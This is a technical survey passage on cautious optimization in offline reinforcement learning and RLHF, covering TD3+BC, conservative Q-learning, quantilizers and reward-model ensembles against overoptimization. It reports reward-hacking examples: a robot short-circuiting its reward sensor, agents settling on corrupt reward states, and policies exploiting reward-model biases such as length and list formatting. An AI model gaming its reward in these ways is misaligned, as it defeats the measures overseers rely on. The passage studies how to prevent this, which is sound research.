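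Fujimoto and Gu found that TD3+BC matched the best earlier methods overall. Results on individual datasets can still differ, because an imitation term pulls the policy toward logged actions whether they were good or bad. *Expert or not?* (2025) explains that pure imitation can do poorly on logs of mixed quality, while offline reinforcement learning can combine useful parts of several mediocre attempts, which requires departing from the average logged behaviour.

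*Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) improves the log before the policy imitates it, by joining parts of logged attempts into better ones and discarding low-quality data. This raised TD3+BC's score on every task tested. The improved version beat both conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, which learns values using only logged actions, on six of nine tasks. On Hopper with medium-replay data, it scored below both, and ordinary TD3+BC scored lower still, so conservative values had an advantage on that mixed log.

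The same experiment shows that bad data can help train the predictor even when they are poor examples for the policy to imitate. Training started on the full log and switched to the improved one later, because a value function trained only on the improved log was expected to be inaccurate. TD3+BC uses a single log to train both the value function and the policy, although the best log for one may not be the best for the other.

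Conservative Q-learning also performs poorly when nearly all the logged behaviour is bad. The table averages the scores that Ni and colleagues compile on the three robots for conservative Q-learning and four methods that estimate uncertainty.

| Method | Form of caution | Random | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | Lower values outside the log | 14.0 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 100.3 | 61.6 |
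| MOPO | Penalty on predicted variance | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| EDAC | Lowest value in an ensemble | 23.4 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | Penalty on disagreement about values | 29.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| VIPO | Penalty on inconsistent values | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |

In 2020, policy constraints and conservative values were attractive in practice because neither needs a reliable estimate of the predictor's error. Methods that do estimate this error have since scored much higher than conservative Q-learning on this benchmark, including on the random logs.

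The comparison still favours the newer methods, partly because MOPO, MOBILE and VIPO learn a model of the environment and train on simulated experience, which conservative Q-learning doesn't do. Ni and colleagues say that researchers commonly tune these methods on their true performance in the environment, which someone with only a log can't do. The tuned settings often include the strength of the caution. The scores therefore show how well each method can do with a good setting, but little about how easy that setting is to find.

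The policies are also less stable than their average scores suggest. Fujimoto and Gu evaluated trained policies over ten episodes and found that the worst episode was often far below the average. Performance also varied widely between the last few evaluations of a training run, so the result depended on exactly when training stopped. Every offline method they tested had both problems, including TD3+BC and conservative Q-learning, while TD3 trained online had neither to the same degree. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the offline policies generalize badly to states missing from the log.

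More recent work combines pessimistic values with a policy held near the data. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) use several logged steps in each target instead of one. This brings the learned values closer to those of the logged behaviour, which keeps the policy near the data without a separate constraint. Kim and Oh designed the method to correct excessive pessimism and report that it consistently beats single-step methods on D4RL.

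*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) keeps TD3+BC's imitation term but changes the actions used in training. It moves each action a short distance in the direction that raises a cautious value, defined as the average of two value estimates minus β times half the gap between them. With β = 1, the setting used throughout the paper, this is the lower of the two estimates. TD3 already uses the lower estimate to compute targets, and the paper's change is to use it to choose actions as well.

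### When a limit on actions is a pessimistic value

For one kind of policy constraint, Ni and colleagues prove that the two placements are the same. The constraint allows only logged actions when the value function looks ahead:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ that the log contains in state s′

This restricts the search over actions and subtracts nothing from the values, so it looks like optimizer-side caution. If the update converges, however, it gives the same values as a robust decision problem, in which an agent prepares for the worst of a set of possible environments. In every environment in the set, logged actions behave as the log indicates. Any other action leads to a dead-end state that the agent can never leave, where rewards can be anything between −r_max and r_max.

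In the worst environment, the dead end gives a reward of −r_max at every step, so an unlogged action has a value of −r_max/(1 − γ). With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, that is −100, the lowest possible return. When a logged action is available, an unrestricted search can do at least as well by choosing it. Forbidding unlogged actions therefore produces the same policy as giving them the worst possible value. Ni and colleagues say that BCQ, BEAR and implicit Q-learning all follow this principle.

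The equivalence depends on a hard boundary between logged and unlogged actions. TD3+BC has no such boundary, since its imitation term allows unlogged actions but penalizes them more the farther they are from the logged ones. Robot actions are also continuous and rarely repeat exactly, so a practical method needs a rule for which actions are close enough to count as logged. If the rule is wrong, the policy can choose an action whose value is overestimated.

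Even with a perfect boundary, the estimated values can exceed the true ones. The robust problem treats the log as exact, so an action that got a high reward by luck in its only trial keeps its inflated value. A deduction proportional to 1/√n, like the one Li and colleagues use for logged rewards, would guard against this error.

Uncertainty penalties correspond to a softer robust problem. Ni and colleagues let the environment differ from the original, subject to a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, instead of restricting it to a fixed set. To a close approximation, planning for the worst case under this KL penalty lowers a value by the variance of the next state's value, divided by twice the penalty's weight. Hahami and colleagues derived a variance penalty of the same form for reward models.

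### Is pessimism the right rule?

These results show what pessimistic methods optimize, but they don't show that an agent should prepare for the worst. Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenge that assumption in the simplest setting, where an agent chooses once from a finite list of actions using logged rewards. They study every rule that picks the action with the highest value of

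average logged reward + b × uncertainty

The rule is pessimistic when b is negative, neutral when b is zero, and optimistic when b is positive. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule are minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule has a substantially better worst case.

Suppose a log contains 10,000 trials of action A, averaging 0.5, and four trials of action B, averaging 0.6. If the uncertainty is 1/√n, it is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B. With b = −1, the scores are 0.49 and 0.10, so the pessimistic rule chooses A. The neutral and optimistic rules both choose B. If B's true average is 0.9, the pessimistic rule loses 0.4 by choosing A. If it is 0.2, the other two rules lose 0.3 by choosing B. Which rule does better depends on the environment and can't be determined from the log.

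Xiao and colleagues show that any algorithm that performs optimally in one environment can do arbitrarily worse than another algorithm in some other environment. They can justify pessimism only by switching to a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best action's value in each environment.

Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) respond in *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* that pessimism still gives a useful guarantee relative to policies that the data cover well. In the example, the pessimist can be confident of an average of at least 0.49, almost as good as always choosing A. Someone who chooses B can't be confident of reaching 0.49, though B may turn out better.

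They prove a version of this for a harder problem. In each round, an adversary sets rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses an action but sees only the reward of an action chosen by a separate, fixed policy π_B. To estimate rewards, the learner divides each observed reward by π_B's probability of choosing that action plus a small constant. The constant makes the estimates slightly too low on average, which is the pessimism. With n rounds and K actions, a suitable learning rate limits the expected loss relative to a comparison policy π* to

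√(2·C·n·log K), where C = Σ_a π*(a)/π_B(a)

C measures coverage, and a smaller C means better coverage. Suppose π_B chooses A 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 118 points relative to always choosing A and about 1,180 relative to always choosing B. Without the small constant, the standard bound is about 1,670 for both. The 1,670 figure is only an upper limit, but in the experiments the unadjusted method sometimes failed to benefit from good coverage.

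Gabbianelli and colleagues say that this doesn't settle whether pessimism is the best approach. Their guarantee also helps little when every well-covered policy is bad, as with the random logs in D4RL. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that if the best policy relies on actions missing from the log, no method can reliably find it without further assumptions.

### Learning without explicit conservatism

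For agents that can keep learning after deployment, Ni and colleagues replace the worst case with an average over all the environments that fit the log, weighted by how plausible each one is. In their first example, one slot machine pays out half the time, and the log contains no plays of a second machine. An ensemble's uncertainty is about ten times larger for the second machine, so an agent with a strong enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first. Their Bayesian agent tries the second machine briefly and then keeps whichever pays better. Over 100 plays, it does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the second machine is bad, and much better if that machine is good.

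NEUBAY, the full method, trains 100 models of the environment on the log. For each simulated run, it picks one model and uses it throughout, so the agent can learn during the run which environment it is in. The policy receives the whole history of the run, not just the current state. NEUBAY subtracts nothing for uncertainty, but it stops a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log.

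Removing the penalty brings back overestimation, which NEUBAY counters with long simulated runs. A target built from H simulated steps contains H predicted rewards plus γ^H times the value function's estimate of all later rewards. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500. Long runs therefore rely less on the value function and more on the environment models, which also have errors. On most tasks, a quarter of NEUBAY's runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, while earlier methods usually stopped after 20 or fewer.

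Stopping runs earlier as a precaution can therefore do harm. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs at a lower level of disagreement, the average score on the 12 D4RL robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, because the shorter runs produced severe overestimation. The stopping rule limited the search to places where the environment models were more reliable, but it made training depend more on the value function, which was less reliable.

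| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robot movement, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL robot movement, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit robotic hand, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze navigation, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

For Adroit and AntMaze, the table shows the best comparison method that also learns a model of the environment. NEUBAY did not have the highest average on any of the four benchmarks, but it set the best known score on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. Ni and colleagues tuned two of its settings separately for each dataset using true performance, as is common for competing methods.

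The quality and variety of the data explain much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate variety, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with little variety. AntMaze was especially difficult because the environment models were inaccurate and rewards were rare.

The D4RL scores only partly support the slot-machine argument, though Ni and colleagues see the low-quality results as evidence for it. NEUBAY averaged 31.9 on the three random logs, more than twice conservative Q-learning's 14.0, but VIPO, which is explicitly conservative, averaged 32.0. Test-time adaptation also explains less of the result than the argument implies. When the agent had no access to the history, its average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL robot movement and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL.

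Adding an uncertainty penalty back into NEUBAY is a more direct test because the rest of the method stays the same. On the D4RL robot tasks, small penalties changed the average score by less than half a point, while the largest lowered it to 57.4. Strong penalties significantly lowered scores on six of eight low-quality datasets. But on Hopper with medium data, where NEUBAY did badly, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best penalty differed between datasets, and in AntMaze every penalty tested lowered the average. Ni and colleagues still suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical, since an agent that learns by trying unfamiliar actions will sometimes try bad ones.

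## Quantilization: choosing at random among the good options

TD3+BC's imitation term keeps a policy near the logged actions, but it doesn't limit the harm a badly wrong predictor can do. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule with such a limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by predicted score, keeps the top fraction q (the top 1 percent if q = 0.01), and picks one of those at random.

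The ranking starts from a base distribution, which has the same role as the reference policy π_ref. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, suggests using the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The quantilizer's probabilities are

P(x) = π_ref(x)/q if x is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

The fraction refers to probability under the base distribution, not to the number of options. A thousand bizarre actions that a human would almost never take may together fill only a tiny part of the top 1 percent. If several outputs tie at the cut-off, they share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities, as defined in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

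### The bound on harm

Let c(x) be the harm that output x causes. It can be any function that is never negative, and nobody needs to know what it is. Since the quantilizer never makes an output more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does,

E_P[c(x)] = Σ P(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (π_ref(x)/q)·c(x) = (1/q)·E_ref[c(x)]

where E_ref is the average over the base distribution. If the base distribution's expected harm is 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.01. It reaches that value only if all the harm comes from outputs in the top 1 percent.

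The bound on expected harm holds however inaccurate the predictor is, even if it was built to favour harmful outputs. Conservative objective models and uncertainty penalties both depend on lowering the right scores, whereas this bound depends only on how harmful the base distribution is.

The same inequality makes a held-out test useful again. Let c(x) be the amount by which the predictor overestimates the score of x, or zero if it doesn't, and let k be the average of c over the base distribution. The quantilizer's average true score is at least its average predicted score minus k/q. In the dosing example, the fitted line overestimates the benefit of a random dose by only about half a point on average, because its large errors all lie between doses 0.99 and 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a random dose between 0.9 and 1. The predicted benefit of these doses averages 94.5, so their true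 benefit must average at least about 89.5. It averages about 91, while the maximizer's dose has a true benefit of 0.

A held-out test must still be large enough to find rare errors. In the four-output example, a test on 500 outputs would miss the badly overrated D about 61 percent of the time and make k look like zero.

### Why the rule is optimal

Suppose we want the highest average predicted score from a policy whose expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution π_ref, whatever the harm function turns out to be. If the harm function is 1 for a single output x and 0 for all others, the policy can't make x more than 1/q times as likely as π_ref does. Any output could be the harmful one, so each output's probability is capped at π_ref(x)/q. The quantilizer is the best policy under these caps. It gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as its cap allows, then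 does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

Quantilization is optimal in this sense only when the harm is completely unknown. If someone knew that D was the only overrated output, they could exclude it and maximize over the rest.

The limit on the search is also a form of pessimism about the predictor. Suppose an adversary can overrate any outputs it likes, as long as the overestimates average k over the base distribution. It would do the most damage by putting all of the error on the output whose probability the new policy has increased most. The policy's guaranteed true score is therefore

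E_π[r(x)] − k·max over x of π(x)/π_ref(x)

For a given maximum ratio 1/q, a quantilizer gives the highest value. KL and chi-squared penalties limit an average over all outputs instead, so both can allow a very large ratio for one rare output. In the four-output example, the KL penalty with β = 0.5 made D about 730 times as likely as before.

The formula can also help to choose q, given a good estimate of k. In that example k is 0.011, and the guarantee is highest at q = 0.1. The quantilizer then picks C 99 percent of the time and D 1 percent, for an average true score of 2.92, compared with a best possible score of 3.

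### Repeated choices

The bound applies to a single choice. If an agent quantilizes T choices separately, a particular sequence of actions can be up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, this factor is 100 for one choice and 10,000 for two. If the base distribution's expected harm over both choices is 0.0001, the bound on the agent's expected harm is 1, compared with 0.01 if the factor had stayed at 100.

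Suppose a system sets 20 valves to open or closed, one after another. The base distribution sets each valve at random, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations causes a flood. If the system quantilizes each valve separately with q = 0.5, it always chooses the position the predictor scores higher. If that is the position that leads to the flood every time, the flood becomes certain, even though no single choice was more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. If the system instead picks one whole combination at random from the top-scoring half, the chance of a flood is at most 2 in 1,048,576.

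Quantilizing each valve separately is safer if each valve causes its own damage regardless of the others and the damages add up, because the total expected damage then stays within 1/q times the base distribution's. But this assumption rules out the harm in the example, which comes from the valves in combination.

Choosing whole plans keeps the factor at 1/q but gives up much of the gain in score. Suppose a plan consists of 100 independent decisions whose scores each follow a normal distribution. Picking each decision from its own top 1 percent raises the total score by about 267 standard deviations of a single decision's score, while picking a whole plan from the top 1 percent raises it by only about 27. Ranking whole plans also requires a predictor that can score them. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

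Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Quantilizing every token with q = 0.5 could make a particular 500-token answer up to 2^500 times as likely, so a useful quantilizer has to rank complete answers instead.

### Best-of-N as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-N already has a limit of this kind. It can only select an output x if x is among its N draws, which has probability at most N·π_ref(x). Its expected harm is therefore at most N times the base distribution's, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. Its average predicted score can't be higher than that quantilizer's, because the quantilizer is optimal under this bound. The table compares the two on the four-output example.

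| Rule | Chance of D | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 3.03 | 2.92 |
| Best-of-10 | 1% | 2.68 | 2.57 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 3.30 | 2.20 |
| Best-of-100 | 10% | 3.29 | 2.24 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 100% | 6.00 | −5.00 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 4.90 | −2.06 |

At q = 0.1, the quantilizer does better because best-of-10 sometimes draws no C and returns B instead. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer does much worse because the top fraction contains only D. Quantilization therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization if q is too small.

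A quantilizer is also easy to approximate by sampling. A system can draw 1,000 outputs, score them, and pick one at random from the best 10. No output is then more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a single draw, which is the same bound as for best-of-100. Drawing 1,000 outputs instead of 100 brings the result closer to a true quantilizer without loosening the bound, but it takes more computation.

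### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues tested quantilization on agents whose observed reward is sometimes wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In their formal model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The two are equal except in corrupt states, and the agent can't tell which states are corrupt.

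Without further assumptions, no agent can do well in every environment. Each environment has a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent's observations stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so behavior that earns a high true reward in one earns a low true reward in the other. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most m of the n states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more.

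Their quantilizing agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there. At least (1 − δ)·n states qualify, and in the worst case all m corrupt states are among them and have a true reward of 0. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

δ·(1 − m/((1 − δ)·n))

A higher δ means a better state if the agent avoids corruption, but it also leaves fewer states to choose from, so corrupt ones make up a larger share. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which guarantees an expected reward of (1 − √(m/n))². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step compared with an agent with access to the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly 1 per step, as can a Bayesian agent designed to account for possible corruption.

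How well randomness protects an agent depends on what the agent randomizes over. Everitt and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that adds randomness to its actions ends up in the corrupt state almost every time, while one that picks at random between the two states has an even chance of reaching the good one. A similar problem arises when an agent must keep moving to earn reward. Many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, so picking among them at random offers little protection. The general version of the agent therefore picks among policies that earn their rewards in different states. Its guarantee is often weak, and Everitt and colleagues say the agent is unsuitable for practical use.

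Their experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The comparison agents used either Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest learned value, or a softmax version, which chooses more randomly but favours actions with higher values. The table shows the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

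| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs, since an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there.

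Empty tiles fall below all three thresholds, so with one goal tile, only the goal and the corrupt tile should qualify. An agent that picked evenly between them would average 0.45 at every threshold, but the quantilizer with δ = 0.8 averaged only 0.05, so the implemented agent evidently didn't choose evenly. With two and four goal tiles, the results are much closer to the expected averages of 0.60 and 0.72. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, but its guarantee doesn't apply because nearly all the tiles have low rewards.

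### What the limit costs

Quantilization requires trust in the base distribution instead of the predictor. If the base distribution causes a disaster 1 percent of the time, the bound on the probability of disaster at q = 0.01 is 100 percent, which offers no protection. A base distribution learned from human behaviour may also contain errors that the humans wouldn't make.

A quantilizer can do harm even when ordinary actions are harmless on balance. Suppose ordinary actions have large unmeasured side effects, with harms that average 10 points and benefits that also average 10, so the base distribution breaks even. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise the average harm to 1,000 points and keep none of the benefits, because the bound limits harms but doesn't protect benefits. MIRI also notes this weakness.

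On unfamiliar inputs, the guarantee on the true score depends on the reward model staying reliable, while the bound on harm depends on the language model. If a reward model trained on news summaries misjudges summaries of contracts, k may be large and the guarantee on the true score weakens. But the bound on harm still holds if the language model's ordinary contract summaries are rarely harmful, however badly the reward model ranks them.

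The cap also applies to good outputs. If the base distribution finds a brilliant solution once in a million draws, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. Finding it half the time would require a q of 0.000002 or less, which would allow a 500,000-fold increase in harm. A more capable optimizer doesn't raise the cap, because once q is fixed, it can only identify the same top fraction more quickly. This protects against a stronger search, but further progress has to come from a better predictor or base distribution.

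Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that limiting optimization is unlikely to be worth its drawbacks. That seems right for problems where the base distribution almost never produces the useful answers, since a safe value of q would rule out most of the benefit.

Quantilization sacrifices much less of the score when good answers are common. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1 percent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.01 percent about 4.0. Narrowing the choice from the top 1 percent to the top 0.01 percent gains only 1.3 standard deviations but multiplies the bound on harm by 100. For a single important decision, giving up that gain may be reasonable when people know that the base distribution is safe but can't tell where the predictor is wrong.

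## KL penalties and reward-model ensembles in the same language-model test

Comparing the two placements of caution on a language model requires a true score for a very large number of answers, and human judgements are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and optimized a language model against each one. Because the gold model can score any answer cheaply, they could follow the "true" score throughout the optimization.

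The test measures how highly the larger gold model scores a method's answers, but that model makes mistakes too, so its scores may differ from what people want. In one example, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a small reward model chose among the sampled answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher predicted score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

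### Two curves for overoptimization

Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The change in gold score is then approximately

best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·log d)

In both formulas, a sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it later falls. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted both a and b to each size of reward model. For reinforcement learning, one value of a worked for every size, so only b changed. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted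 the results up to N = 60,000.

Random noise in the small model's scores can't easily explain the fall. If each score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of every predicted gain would be real and the gold score would keep rising. A fall requires something else, such as heavier-tailed noise or answers so unlike the training data that the reward model misjudges them. Gao and colleagues expect unfamiliar answers to explain most of the fall. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, which fits this explanation if larger models generalize better.

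The larger language model did not overoptimize more than the smaller one. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and with almost the same gap between predicted and gold scores. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

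### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained the same policy against the same reward model with KL penalties of different sizes. All the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a larger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve. They therefore found that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

The penalty improved the predicted score at a given KL divergence, as the formula implies, but not the gold score, so the gap between the two grew. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments for this reason. Given their warning about training settings, the result doesn't show that KL penalties act like early stopping in general.

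If the KL penalty only determines where the run stops, someone still has to choose the stopping point, and ordinary training has no gold score to show where the peak is.

### A stopping rule that needs to know the error

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a rule for when to stop optimizing that doesn't require measuring the true score. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. To get the policy's return, they multiply each frequency by its reward and add up the results. Predicted rewards and true rewards are therefore two directions in the space of frequencies. After removing differences between the rewards that don't affect how policies rank, they use the angle between the two directions to measure how wrong the predictor is.

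The rule requires an upper bound θ on this angle. After each update, the optimizer divides the gain in predicted return by the distance the frequencies moved. This ratio is highest when the policy moves directly along the predicted rewards. The optimizer should stop when the next update's ratio would fall below sin θ times that maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, it stops when an update would gain less than half as much per unit of distance as the best possible move.

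An update at an angle φ to the predicted rewards achieves cos φ times the maximum possible gain in predicted return. The true rewards may differ in direction from the predicted rewards by up to θ, so the update could lower the true return if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. Early updates can usually follow the direction of the predicted rewards, but later ones have to turn away from it because no action can have a negative frequency.

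Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 runs. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimization as soon as the return under any reward function within θ could fall, even if the return under most of them would still rise.

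Overestimating θ only reduces the reward, but underestimating it can, in the worst case, be as bad as optimizing without a rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from a limited number of expert judgements. The rule limits the search, but like an uncertainty penalty, it depends on knowing how wrong the predictor may be. The frequencies would also be hard to estimate for a language model, because the possible states include every partial answer.

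### Five reward models under two optimizers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added predictor-side caution to Gao and colleagues' test. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy had 1.4 billion, and most of their small reward models had 44 million each. In one version, they reversed 25 percent of the gold model's labels because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

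They trained five reward models on the same labels. The models differed only in their random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. They combined the five scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the five
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the five

Averaging the ensemble members' scores is not conservative, because one member that greatly overrates an answer can still raise the answer's average. Taking the lowest score protects against this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer.

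For best-of-N, Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. They found no overoptimization with either conservative score, but they did find it with the mean when the labels were noisy. All three ensembles outperformed the average single reward model, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. Some of the benefit therefore came from averaging, as in the protein and robot designs, but averaging alone did not prevent overoptimization.

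Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the conservative scores reduced it but did not eliminate it. With a KL weight of 0.01, they prevented it without a notable loss of performance. Preventing it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, 20 times larger, and the final gold score was significantly lower. The ensembles remained stable at the small weight even when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

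The variance penalty worked by keeping the policy away from most answers on which the ensemble members disagreed. With noisy labels, the variance among the five members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when PPO optimized their mean, but to only about 1.2 times when PPO optimized the variance-penalized score.

A held-out test would not have shown which reward models needed this protection. The single model with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

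The sample answers show a limit of the gold score. Preventing overoptimization of a reward model doesn't make a policy's answers true. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained on the conservative scores avoided this repetition, but two of them gave wrong distances, one placing the airport 43 miles away and the other 70 miles east of the city.

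### When all the members are wrong

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles. They trained most of their reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They also varied pretraining, not just the final training stage. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and trained five reward models from each, giving 25 per task.

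The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more and tended to overrate the same answers. An ensemble like that of Coste and colleagues, whose members all start from the same pretrained model, may therefore understate the uncertainty in its scores.

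Combining the scores also requires a common zero point. Preference data determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt and fit the data equally well. That model would rarely supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero.

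The ensembles did help. In best-of-N summarization, answers chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90 percent for one with separate pretraining. The method of combining scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top. Taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, unlike in Coste and colleagues' test.

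Under reinforcement learning, even the ensembles with separate pretraining rewarded some bad habits that all their members shared:

| Task | What changed during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | The share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the preference data to about 50 percent |
| Summaries of online posts | Summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages |
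| Factually consistent news summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

The preference data only partly explain these habits. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the data don't obviously explain why the reward models favoured them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members extrapolated in the same wrong direction on answers far from the training data, so their disagreement gave little warning of the error.

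This may also explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, and such errors have no consistent direction for every ensemble member to learn, whereas a slight human preference for length affects every member in the same way. An uncertainty penalty can reduce random errors much more easily than shared ones. Correcting a shared error requires new information about it, which adversarially trained reward models get from answers that exploit the current model.

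Eisenstein and colleagues judged outputs first with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, then with a separate language model that had not seen those data. They found more overoptimization with the second judge. A judge that shares the reward models' training data may share their errors, so agreement with it is weaker evidence of quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues see a KL penalty and an ensemble as complementary. The penalty limits how far the policy moves toward any error, including one that all ensemble members share, but it also restricts improvements that the reward models judge correctly. For a given KL divergence, an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately usually gave a better result.

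Running five full reward models takes a lot of compute, and most ways to reduce it make the members more alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use less compute because their members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added components. Members that share a pretrained network are also likely to share its errors.

### Staying within the reward model's training data

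*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that uses the reward model's training data to decide where to be cautious. The method gives the reward model a second output, which predicts the next token in the answers it was trained on. A token chosen by the policy is unsupported if these data would not contain it at that point, and any answer containing an unsupported token is also unsupported.

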